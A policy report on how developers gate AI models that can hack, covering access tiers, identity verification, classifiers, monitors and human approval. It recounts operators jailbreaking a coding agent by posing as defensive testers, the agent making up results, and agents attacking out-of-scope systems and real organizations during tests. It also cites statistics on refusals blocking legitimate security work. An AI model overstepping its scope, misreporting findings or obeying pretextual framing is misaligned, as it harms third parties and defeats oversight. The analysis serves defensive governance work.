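# Gating AI models that can hack: access tiers, identity checks, monitoring and human approval

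## Why AI models that can hack are gated, and what the gates are

Some AI models can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. Security teams want this ability to fix flaws before attackers exploit them, but criminals and hostile states want it to break into systems. The companies that develop the strongest models therefore restrict part of this ability with gates, which are checks that a person must pass before getting a capability or that an AI system must pass before taking an action.

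An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a software flaw to do something the system's owner has not allowed, such as copying a customer database. A flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about is called a zero-day, and it has no fix yet. A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner has permitted, usually by hiring someone, to find weaknesses. Its scope is the written list of systems and actions the permission covers. Nearly all of a penetration tester's skills and tools are dual use, meaning they serve both attack and defence. AI models now do such work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, sometimes for hours without a person directing them.

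### The same request from a tester and a criminal

Suppose a hospital hires a tester to attack its patient portal. The tester gives an AI model the portal's code and asks it to find a flaw in the login page and write an exploit for it. The exploit shows the hospital whether a suspected weakness exposes patient records, which helps it decide what to repair first. A criminal with the same code could make the same request and would receive the same exploit. The two cases differ in whether the hospital agreed to the attack and what happens to the exploit afterwards, but the request doesn't show either.

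*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may be the first step towards a patch or a break-in.

Asking users why they want help with hacking does little to prevent misuse, because a criminal can make up a legitimate reason. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the operators told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organizations, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. It also made up some results, so the operators had to check its findings by hand.

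If a developer refused every request of this kind, the hospital would lose its test. OpenAI concedes that earlier restrictions got in the way of good-faith work for this reason. To help the tester and stop the criminal, a developer needs evidence beyond the text of the request: who is asking, what the account has done before, and whether the target's owner has given permission.

### What the models can do

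How much the gates matter depends on what the models behind them can do. OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, which ties each level of dangerous capability to the safeguards it requires. A model reaches the top level for cybersecurity, "Critical", if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity level in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. Hardened systems are those whose owners have added protections beyond the ordinary ones. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

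In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, was at this level. On September 1 OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was, making Astra the first model it had given this rating. OpenAI had delayed parts of the work to strengthen its protections, and it released Astra two days after confirming the rating.

The best evidence for the rating comes from two trials in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser after 29 hours. That build lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the other trial, on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

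Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, deserves less weight because its training data probably included some of those flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling another. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this set, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

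An outside lab, Irregular, found more mixed results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks on real software and hardware, Astra had a 39 percent success rate on hard challenges, against 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top class. These results don't contradict OpenAI's trials, which used different targets and let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once. They do mean there is less public evidence that Astra can break into "many" hardened systems, as the first condition requires, than that it can break into some.

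The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs tests that are closer to the second condition, attacks from start to finish. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

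AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had solved it, taking over the network in every completed run, although the range's designers had not planted a route in. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

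The conditions of the test favoured the attacker in several ways, which Help Net Security sets out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026):

- AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards against hacking.
- The network ran automated protection software, but no security staff watched it or responded.
- One Windows protection for stored passwords was off, because it worked badly with the simulation's virtual machines.
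- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside. They still had no passwords.

The lack of internet access and human help also held the models back, and AISI expects that better tools, a larger budget or a skilled person steering the agent would improve the results. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment found in most companies, and it is hard to say whether this made it easier or harder to attack. *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy technology chief, warned against reading the result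 as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. Haigh still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

The missing safeguards are the condition that matters most for gating. A member of the public who asked the released model for the same attack would first have to get past its refusals and OpenAI's monitoring, so $168 is the price only for someone who is already past those safeguards.

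### Three dangers

The most obvious danger is a malicious customer who signs up under a real or false name and uses the model to carry out attacks. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign is one example. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI assumes that an attacker will split the work into harmless-looking steps and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products. It most wants to prevent an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. A verified tester who knowingly goes outside the agreed scope is a milder case of the same problem.

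Another danger is that an outsider uses the access of an honest customer who has passed every check, through a stolen password, a leaked access key or a hijacked computer. When OpenAI first began asking developers for identity documents, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that criminals get into a machine that is logging in and hijack the credential (*OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*). Gating itself adds to this risk, because an account that can do more than the public version is more worth stealing.

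The remaining danger is that an agent can exceed its instructions without any malicious person involved, for example by attacking a system outside the scope because that looks like the quickest way to finish its task. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then built a test based on the incident, with decoy targets in the systems surrounding the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56 percent of trials, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

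That is a large improvement on one kind of temptation, but it has not carried over to every other kind. AISI found in September that Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software that the victim relies on. During one of AISI's own routine cyber evaluations, agents that it was testing took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. OpenAI had added a caution to its system card on September 9, almost three weeks before AISI published the simulation results, that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

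### The gates in order

Developers place six gates between a would-be user and a finished attack. A customer meets them roughly in the following order.

The first gate is admission, where the developer decides who may use a model at all, or who may use a version that refuses less. It is meant to stop malicious customers, and it can greatly change how much help a user gets. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that called for a demonstration exploit, while the version for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue, completed 92 percent.

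An identity check helps the developer decide whom to admit. Applicants show who they are, and some developers also screen their background and purpose, a practice banks call "know your customer". A criminal then needs a credible false identity, and a banned customer cannot simply return under another name. Neither admission nor a one-time identity check stops an outsider from taking over an approved account later.

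After a customer gains access, a classifier, which is a smaller AI system, labels each request or the model's answer as allowed or not. Developers also train the model itself to refuse. These checks apply to every message, so they cover an intruder using the account as well as its owner. They have trouble telling a security tester from a criminal, however, because they rely mostly on the text. OpenAI partly addresses this by also using what it knows about the account. For users it considers higher risk, Astra refuses most of the dual-use work that it would otherwise do. OpenAI warned at the launch that its checks might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no apparent connection to security.

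In account investigations, staff and automated tools review activity over days and across accounts to find misuse that a single request would not reveal, such as a harmful project split into harmless-looking pieces. They can also notice when an account's activity no longer matches its owner's usual behavior, which makes investigation one of the few gates with a real chance of catching stolen access. But investigation is slow, and an attack may be over before anyone reviews the account.

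The gate that most directly addresses an agent exceeding its instructions is approval before an action. Before a risky step, the agent or its software asks a person or an automated reviewer for permission. For Astra, OpenAI adds a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and actions and can pause a task. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then be able to review what the agent was doing and let it continue. The monitor runs alongside the agent without holding up each step, so some damage can occur before the pause. Where the user gives the approval, the gate offers no protection against a malicious user, who will approve the attack.

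The last gate is withdrawal of access, in which the developer closes an account, cancels a key or switches off a model. This works against all three dangers, but only after someone has noticed a problem. It can also cut off legitimate users. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

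### How the gates came into use

Developers added these gates piecemeal, as the models improved. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced verification for organizations that build on its models, to curb misuse in general. A representative had to show a government identity document, and each document could be used to verify only one organization every 90 days. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI launched a scheme specifically for hacking, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals more capable or more permissive models based on who they are. It launched alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In April 2026 Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview,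 restricting the whole model to selected partners. Within weeks AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable at cyberattacks, as The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In September OpenAI released Astra, which it rated Critical, but put it on general sale and restricted only the most advanced security work.

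## Access tiers: who may use which capability

An access tier is a level of permission that determines which models a user gets and which requests the developer blocks. Anthropic and OpenAI both sort security professionals into tiers, while Google keeps its most cyber-capable models for partners it chooses. All three want defenders to have more help than attackers. Anthropic gives every approved user the same models but varies the work they may do by tier. OpenAI also varies the models, and users in its lower tier get no extra freedom on the newest ones.

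### Why defenders should get more access than attackers

Specialists in AI policy call this approach differential access. They argue that a developer does better to give some defenders early access to a flaw-finding model, even if it is too dangerous for general release, than to judge it only by the harm it could do and withhold it from everybody. Determined attackers won't go without such a model for long. They can steal one or wait for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, to catch up, and a hostile state can build its own. Defenders who had no access in the meantime would then face new attacks with outdated tools.

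How widely a developer should offer access depends on what the model can do. The developer can release a weak model openly and encourage security teams to adopt it. For a stronger model, the developer should vet users and limit what each may do. If a model would give a small criminal gang the skills of a state's hackers, the developer should refuse access by default, admit only a few organizations, and monitor them closely.

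To choose those few, a developer has to consider how much other people depend on a defender and how well the defender can protect its access. A company that makes an operating system does well on both counts because its repairs reach everyone who uses the system, and it has staff to keep intruders out of its accounts. A small water utility is a harder case because an attack on it could harm a whole town, but it may employ nobody who can use the model or secure the login. Tiers that reward good security therefore tend to favour organizations that are already well defended. A developer can reduce this bias by giving weaker organizations the results of the model's work, such as a tested repair, instead of the model itself.

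How much the head start helps also depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws they find. OpenAI points out in *Daybreak securing the world* that reporting a flaw doesn't protect anyone by itself. Someone has to confirm the flaw, test a patch and get it installed. If approved researchers find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, the extra access mainly adds to the list of unfixed flaws.

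### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with strict limits on access. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small, invited group of organizations that secure critical software. Anthropic says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it wanted to give them time to find and fix flaws before similar models reached the public or attackers. One later extension added about 150 organizations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

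Outsiders had no formal way to apply for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organizations privately lobbying Anthropic for two months. This probably favours large firms and those with contacts at the company.

In June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that blocked much security work, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing members. Two months later Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 by letting business customers scan their code with it through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, and a person must approve each patch before anyone applies it. Customers can't instruct the model through the scan, so they can't ask it to turn a finding into an exploit.

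Anthropic reasons that the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model. Giving users only the finished results reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it. A detailed list of flaws would still help an attacker who managed to scan someone else's code, so the rule that customers scan only code they own still matters.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Security professionals outside Glasswing apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Until October it had a single level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers in place in early December, which all include recent Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Nobody needs a tier to review code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts, since the public models help with those.

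| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, building ways to detect attacks, sorting and validating reported flaws | Authorized penetration tests, imitating known attackers, building attack tools, developing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure to test it, research into the most severe techniques |
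| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand | None |

The main difference between the first two tiers is that the first allows users to confirm a flaw, while the second allows them to build something to attack with. Red Team Access is for penetration testing firms and for red teams, the staff who attack their own organization's systems to test its defences. Specialized Access, the top tier, is for a much smaller group that tests systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Running a power grid doesn't qualify a company for Specialized Access, and Anthropic steers most infrastructure operators towards Defense Access. Applicants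 for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test such systems and list the work they can't do with Red Team Access. Those who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait.

Higher tiers require more documents and stricter login and device security. Anthropic counts every administrator in Claude Console, where developers manage their access, towards the limit of 75 or 25 users. An organization that exceeds the limit loses its access in every workspace until it is back under. Only people on the team named in the application may join. A small group gives an intruder fewer accounts to steal, but the limit does not restrict how much work an agent can do from each one.

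No tier permits the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion or election interference. Anthropic also bars any request with stated malicious intent, but this rule doesn't catch people who hide their intent. Approved users still get some refusals for permitted work, which Anthropic says it is trying to reduce.

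Approval normally covers only an organization's own code and systems, which complicates ordinary penetration testing. The hospital's tester in the earlier example would need Red Team Access and then a second approval to offer a "managed service", in which the hospital receives a report that the tester's staff have reviewed but never instructs the model or sees its raw answers. Anthropic aims to decide on such services in about a week. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

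Some organizations may be denied access altogether because of where they operate or whom they work for, even if they are honest, skilled and well secured. Under the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic looks beyond identity and considers whether a government could compel an organization to hand over its access, and whether someone could divert the capability to another use. It is also more cautious with companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

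### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI split its trusted-access scheme into two tiers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue is the starting point for most defenders and covers work such as code review, malware analysis, incident response and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and research into new flaws. In August OpenAI presented both tiers as open to individuals, but it now accepts Red applications only from organizations, though a few individuals have access as exceptions.

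The tiers loosen two separate checks: the filters around a model and the refusals it learned in training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that the Blue tier removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused some requests, such as penetration tests of live systems. The Red tier added models that OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

OpenAI measured the effect using requests for advanced attack work, such as getting past a login or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0 percent. An older Red model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3 percent, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

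These percentages measure how often a model complies, not how well it does the work. According to OpenAI's post, the new model did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. This contradicts the claim in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) that the new model beat OpenAI's others at every task. A security team with Red access may still want the general model for some jobs.

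Blue can make a much bigger difference to less extreme requests, as it did when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on demonstration exploits. Yet the current rules from OpenAI reserve this freedom on Astra for organizations that also have Red approval:

| Model | No tier | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
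| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, for existing customers only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

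GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November, is a version of Astra with further training for vulnerability research. OpenAI rates it Critical. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that selected Red customers got it first and that the rest would get it over the following weeks. Access requires separate approval, which in effect makes it a third tier, above Red. An organization must also complete a security setup before its staff can use the model.

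After approval, an owner of the organization still has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects, and the user then has to turn it on for the request. Daybreak is off by default in Codex. A program that sends requests directly to the model has to specify the Daybreak tier in its settings. Specifying Red doesn't switch the program to a Cyber model, which it must select separately.

This arrangement keeps one team's approval from applying to the whole company. The same business may use OpenAI's models for security research and for a customer-service chatbot, and without the switches, a stranger using the chatbot could benefit from the security team's approval. OpenAI tells customers to keep Daybreak off for all such traffic. The switches do little to stop an intruder who takes over a security researcher's account, because the intruder can turn Daybreak on too.

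Approved users may test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI directs companies that want to serve outside customers to a separate partner program.

### Google's restricted models

Google relies more on controlling who uses the model and through which tool. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and patching flaws, and restricted it to governments and trusted partners in a pilot. They would use it through CodeMender, an agent built for the same purpose. Google said it restricted access because the model is dual-use, and that the pilot would give defenders a head start.

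Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes a larger scheme, the Fairwind Program, for a "trusted group" of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security companies. Only some of these partners get the special Gemini cyber models. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* adds that Google does due diligence on participants and restricts dual-use tasks. As with Claude Security, much of the control comes from the tool, because an agent built for repair gives a customer less room to ask for an attack than an open prompt does.

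### One known flaw at three levels

Suppose the hospital's own security team learns that its patient portal has a published flaw. A patch exists, but installing it means taking the portal offline, so the team first wants to confirm that an attacker could exploit the flaw there.

Without a tier, the team will probably get help with related work but no exploit. In an example OpenAI has published, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a demonstration exploit for a critical flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. By default, the system either flags the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk and points the user to the trusted-access program, or declines to write the exploit and offers safer help, including a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions and rules for spotting attacks in the logs. The scanner would show whether the hospital runs the flawed version, which may be reason enough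 to patch, but not whether the hospital's other defences already stop the attack.

At the middle level, the team could also check the weakness on its own copy of the portal, because Anthropic's Defense Access covers the validation of flaws. With Daybreak Blue, it could use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals, but the standard safeguards would apply if it chose GPT-6.2 Astra. Models still refuse some requests at this level. In one of the examples OpenAI published in August, a user asks for a tool that gets past the password protection on Apple computers and reads a browser's stored login data. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with Blue switched on, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused with Red, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

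The top level, Daybreak Red, suits a team that wants to imitate the whole attack. The team could ask a Cyber model to build the exploit, combine it with others and see how far an intruder would get. Anthropic allows the same work under its second tier, Red Team Access. The Specialized Access tier is meant for power grids and bank transfers, so it would add little for a patient portal. Many hospitals will have no red team and would have to hire an outside firm, which would need its own approval.

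### The government's part in admission

The US government can help developers choose some of these users. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave it a role before release. The order told agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The government and the developer would then choose those partners together.

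The order states that it doesn't authorize any mandatory licence for releasing a model. But ten days later the government used other powers to impose the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz report. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the clearance covered more than 100 companies and institutions. All were American, and there were perhaps half as many as had been in Glasswing. In the same week OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, after a request from the administration.

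The government kept its influence over admission after it lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said at the time that the company was still coordinating with officials to restore Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. The government now helps review every application for Specialized Access in depth, which is one reason Anthropic sets no target time for that tier. Glasswing members move into it without a new review for current models.

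Outsiders can't see how the government makes these choices. The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but decided not to publish it. Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that nobody outside knew who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

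The hacking tests could show attackers what the models can do, which is a good reason to keep them secret. That reason applies less well to the rules for choosing partners. A company that is not chosen has no published standard to cite in challenging the decision. Anthropic itself has asked for a durable, transparent process that applies equally to all leading developers.

### Narrow or wide admission

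Anthropic and OpenAI agree that defenders should get more help than the public, but they have disagreed about how many to admit. Anthropic argued in April that Mythos was too good at finding flaws to distribute widely. Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers have the same ability, and each new user with direct access might misuse the model or lose control of an account. Anthropic therefore widened access in steps as it developed better safeguards, starting with organizations whose repairs protect many others.

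OpenAI replies that a few large companies can't defend everyone. Local governments and infrastructure operators have to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and OpenAI argues that the best defensive tools shouldn't be "concentrated in the hands of a few". It expects attackers to use AI at great speed and scale, so delay is risky too. It concedes that models with reduced safeguards add risks, from misuse and from the model's own behaviour, but considers broad access for defenders important enough to accept them. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. It is also backing a $1 billion program to subsidize access for government agencies and essential services with little money. Organizations that lack the staff to use the models themselves can go through partners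 such as IBM and Accenture, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

Much of the disagreement is about how soon attackers will have similar models. If attackers are years behind, a small group of software makers can fix many flaws before they catch up, and admitting more people mainly adds risk. If attackers are only months behind, most defenders will face the attacks before they get access. Some researchers believe attackers have already caught up far enough to matter. According to The Vanguard USA, citing a TechCrunch report, they complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Their complaint supports loosening the middle tier, where those limits apply. It is a weaker argument for opening up GPT-6 Cyber, unless open-weight models can match that too.

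In practice the two companies' access rules have become more similar, but Anthropic is now the more generous in letting individuals use its strongest model for defensive work. An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access, with a target turnaround of two days, and use Mythos 5.2 for defence. With Daybreak Blue, the same researcher can use GPT-6.2 Astra only with its standard safeguards. Neither company normally admits individuals to the tier meant for exploit development.

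Alex Goller, of the security company Illumio, told Poireault that OpenAI's two tiers were "a good first step". Goller noted that Blue closed a gap that had left Hugging Face's staff unable to use the leading models while they responded to the July break-in. But Goller argued that the most important controls are in the customer's own network, where the customer can watch what an agent does and restrict what it can reach.

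Commercial interests complicate Anthropic's and OpenAI's arguments. Axios observes that selective access lets the companies earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities from the public. Security firms compete with one another, so a firm that is refused access can lose business as well as lack a useful tool. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security products, so some of the firms applying to them for access are potential competitors.

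## Verifying who the applicant is

Anthropic and OpenAI use an outside company, Persona Identities, to check the identity of people who apply for their security tiers. Persona examines applicants' documents and faces and reports the result to the developer. The developer then decides whether to grant access, and it can reject an applicant who passed the identity check.

### Checking an individual

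An independent researcher who wants Anthropic's Defense Access signs in to an online portal with a paid account and chooses to verify as an individual. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists accepted documents, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card. The researcher needs the physical document, because Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots, digital licences and temporary paper IDs. Persona may also ask for a live selfie taken with a phone.

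Comparing the selfie with the passport photo helps catch applicants who have borrowed or stolen a genuine passport. A live picture is harder to fake than an uploaded one, but a good forgery or an AI-generated face might still get through. Both the document check and the selfie check therefore depend on how well the software detects fakes.

According to Persona, automated systems apply fixed rules to the submission and may compare it with public records and check it for signs of fraud, depending on what the client requires. The client gets a status such as "verified" or "not verified", sometimes with supporting information. The researcher also describes the planned security work and accepts the program's terms. Anthropic doesn't ask for professional certificates at this tier.

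OpenAI's check for individuals is similar. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and other "trust signals", such as the health of the applicant's device. Applicants must be at least 18. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could improve others' security, so two people with equally good documents could get different decisions.

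Banks' know-your-customer checks go further than matching a face to a passport. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025) explains that, under international standards, banks should verify their clients, identify who ultimately owns a client company, and understand the purpose of the relationship. Banks also screen clients against blacklists. According to a case study by Persona, OpenAI used Persona to screen its ordinary customers this way because asking everyone for a government ID seemed excessive. Such screening can catch a sanctioned person who applies under their own name, but not a criminal who isn't on a list.

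### Checking an organization

Anthropic asks an organization for its legal name, address and business registration number, and for the applicant's identity documents. The applicant must be an owner or administrator of the organization's account and should use an email address on the organization's domain, if it has one. The registration number helps show that the company exists. The email address and account role connect the applicant to it, since anyone can look up a real company's registration details.

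Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider also have to link their cloud account, which for some providers means running a command in that account. Anthropic uses this step to confirm that the applicant administers the account. It is better evidence than a typed account number because it requires control of the account.

An organization applying to OpenAI first fills in a form. Persona then emails the contact named on the form to carry out a "Know Your Business" check, and OpenAI does its own eligibility and suitability checks, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. In the August version of the form, the signer also had to declare that they had the authority to sign and the necessary internal approvals.

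The legal terms attached to that form, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, make giving false information a material breach of contract. If someone violates the terms using the customer's approved accounts or keys and this harms a third party, the customer must cover OpenAI's resulting costs. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. These terms give an established company a strong financial reason to tell the truth and supervise its staff. A shell company with no assets has much less to lose, and a foreign intelligence service may be beyond the reach of any court.

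A properly registered company can also be a front, so banks have to look for the ultimate owner. Anthropic's list of details to prepare doesn't include owners, although Persona or Anthropic's reviewers may look into them.

### Evidence of legitimate work

Anthropic asks for proof of professional standing from organizations that want Red Team Access, the tier that permits exploit development. The evidence depends on the type of applicant:

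| Applicant | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
| Security or penetration testing firm | One of: a recent credit for a published flaw, the right to assign official numbers to flaws, full membership in an international forum of incident response teams, or a testing accreditation |
| Smaller testing firm with none of these | All of: a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two or more certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months |
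| A company's own red team | Proof of the company's security program; the team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and certifications, public work or a redacted test report |
| Government red team | The same as a company's own team, without proof of a security program |

The credits come from the CVE system, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number. Accreditations such as CREST and the British government's CHECK scheme apply to testing firms, while certifications such as OSCP and GPEN belong to individual testers who have passed an exam. A company can use an outside audit, the cybersecurity section of its annual report, or a program of paying outsiders who report flaws that has run for at least a year to prove that it has a security program. Operators of critical infrastructure must also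 show their listing in a sector registry.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and the name on it must match the applicant's. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Redacted reports are harder to check because the redactions that protect the client also remove the details that would let a reviewer confirm that the test took place.

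The standard for established firms looks fairly low, since one recent CVE credit is enough to meet it. AI models can now find flaws themselves, so a credit is also weaker evidence of the recipient's skill than it once was. Anthropic does warn that the listed evidence doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers can still turn down a firm with a thin record.

### Identity, skill, intent and consent

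These documents answer different questions. A dishonest tester can have a genuine passport and an excellent certificate. A skilled researcher with good intentions can attack a website without its owner's permission. To know that a request is legitimate, a developer would need to establish that the applicant's identity is real, that the person is qualified, that the intent is good, and that the owner of the target has consented. The usual evidence covers the first two much better than the others:

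| Evidence | Is the identity real? | Is the person qualified? | Is the intent good? | Did the target's owner consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government ID and live selfie | Yes, if the check catches fakes | No | No | No |
| Company registration, domain email and administrator role | Yes, for the company and the applicant's link to it | No | No | No |
| Sanctions screening | No | No | Rules out listed people only | No |
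| Individual certification | No | Yes | No | No |
| Credit for a published flaw | No | Partly | Slightly, if the finder reported it responsibly | No |
| Firm's accreditation | Supports it | Yes | Slightly, because the firm has a reputation to lose | No |
| Redacted contract, report or client reference | No | Partly | Slightly | At most for a past test |
| Employer's statement that it checks staff backgrounds | No | No | Slightly | No |
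| Applicant's statement that each test has approval | No | No | No | Only as a promise |

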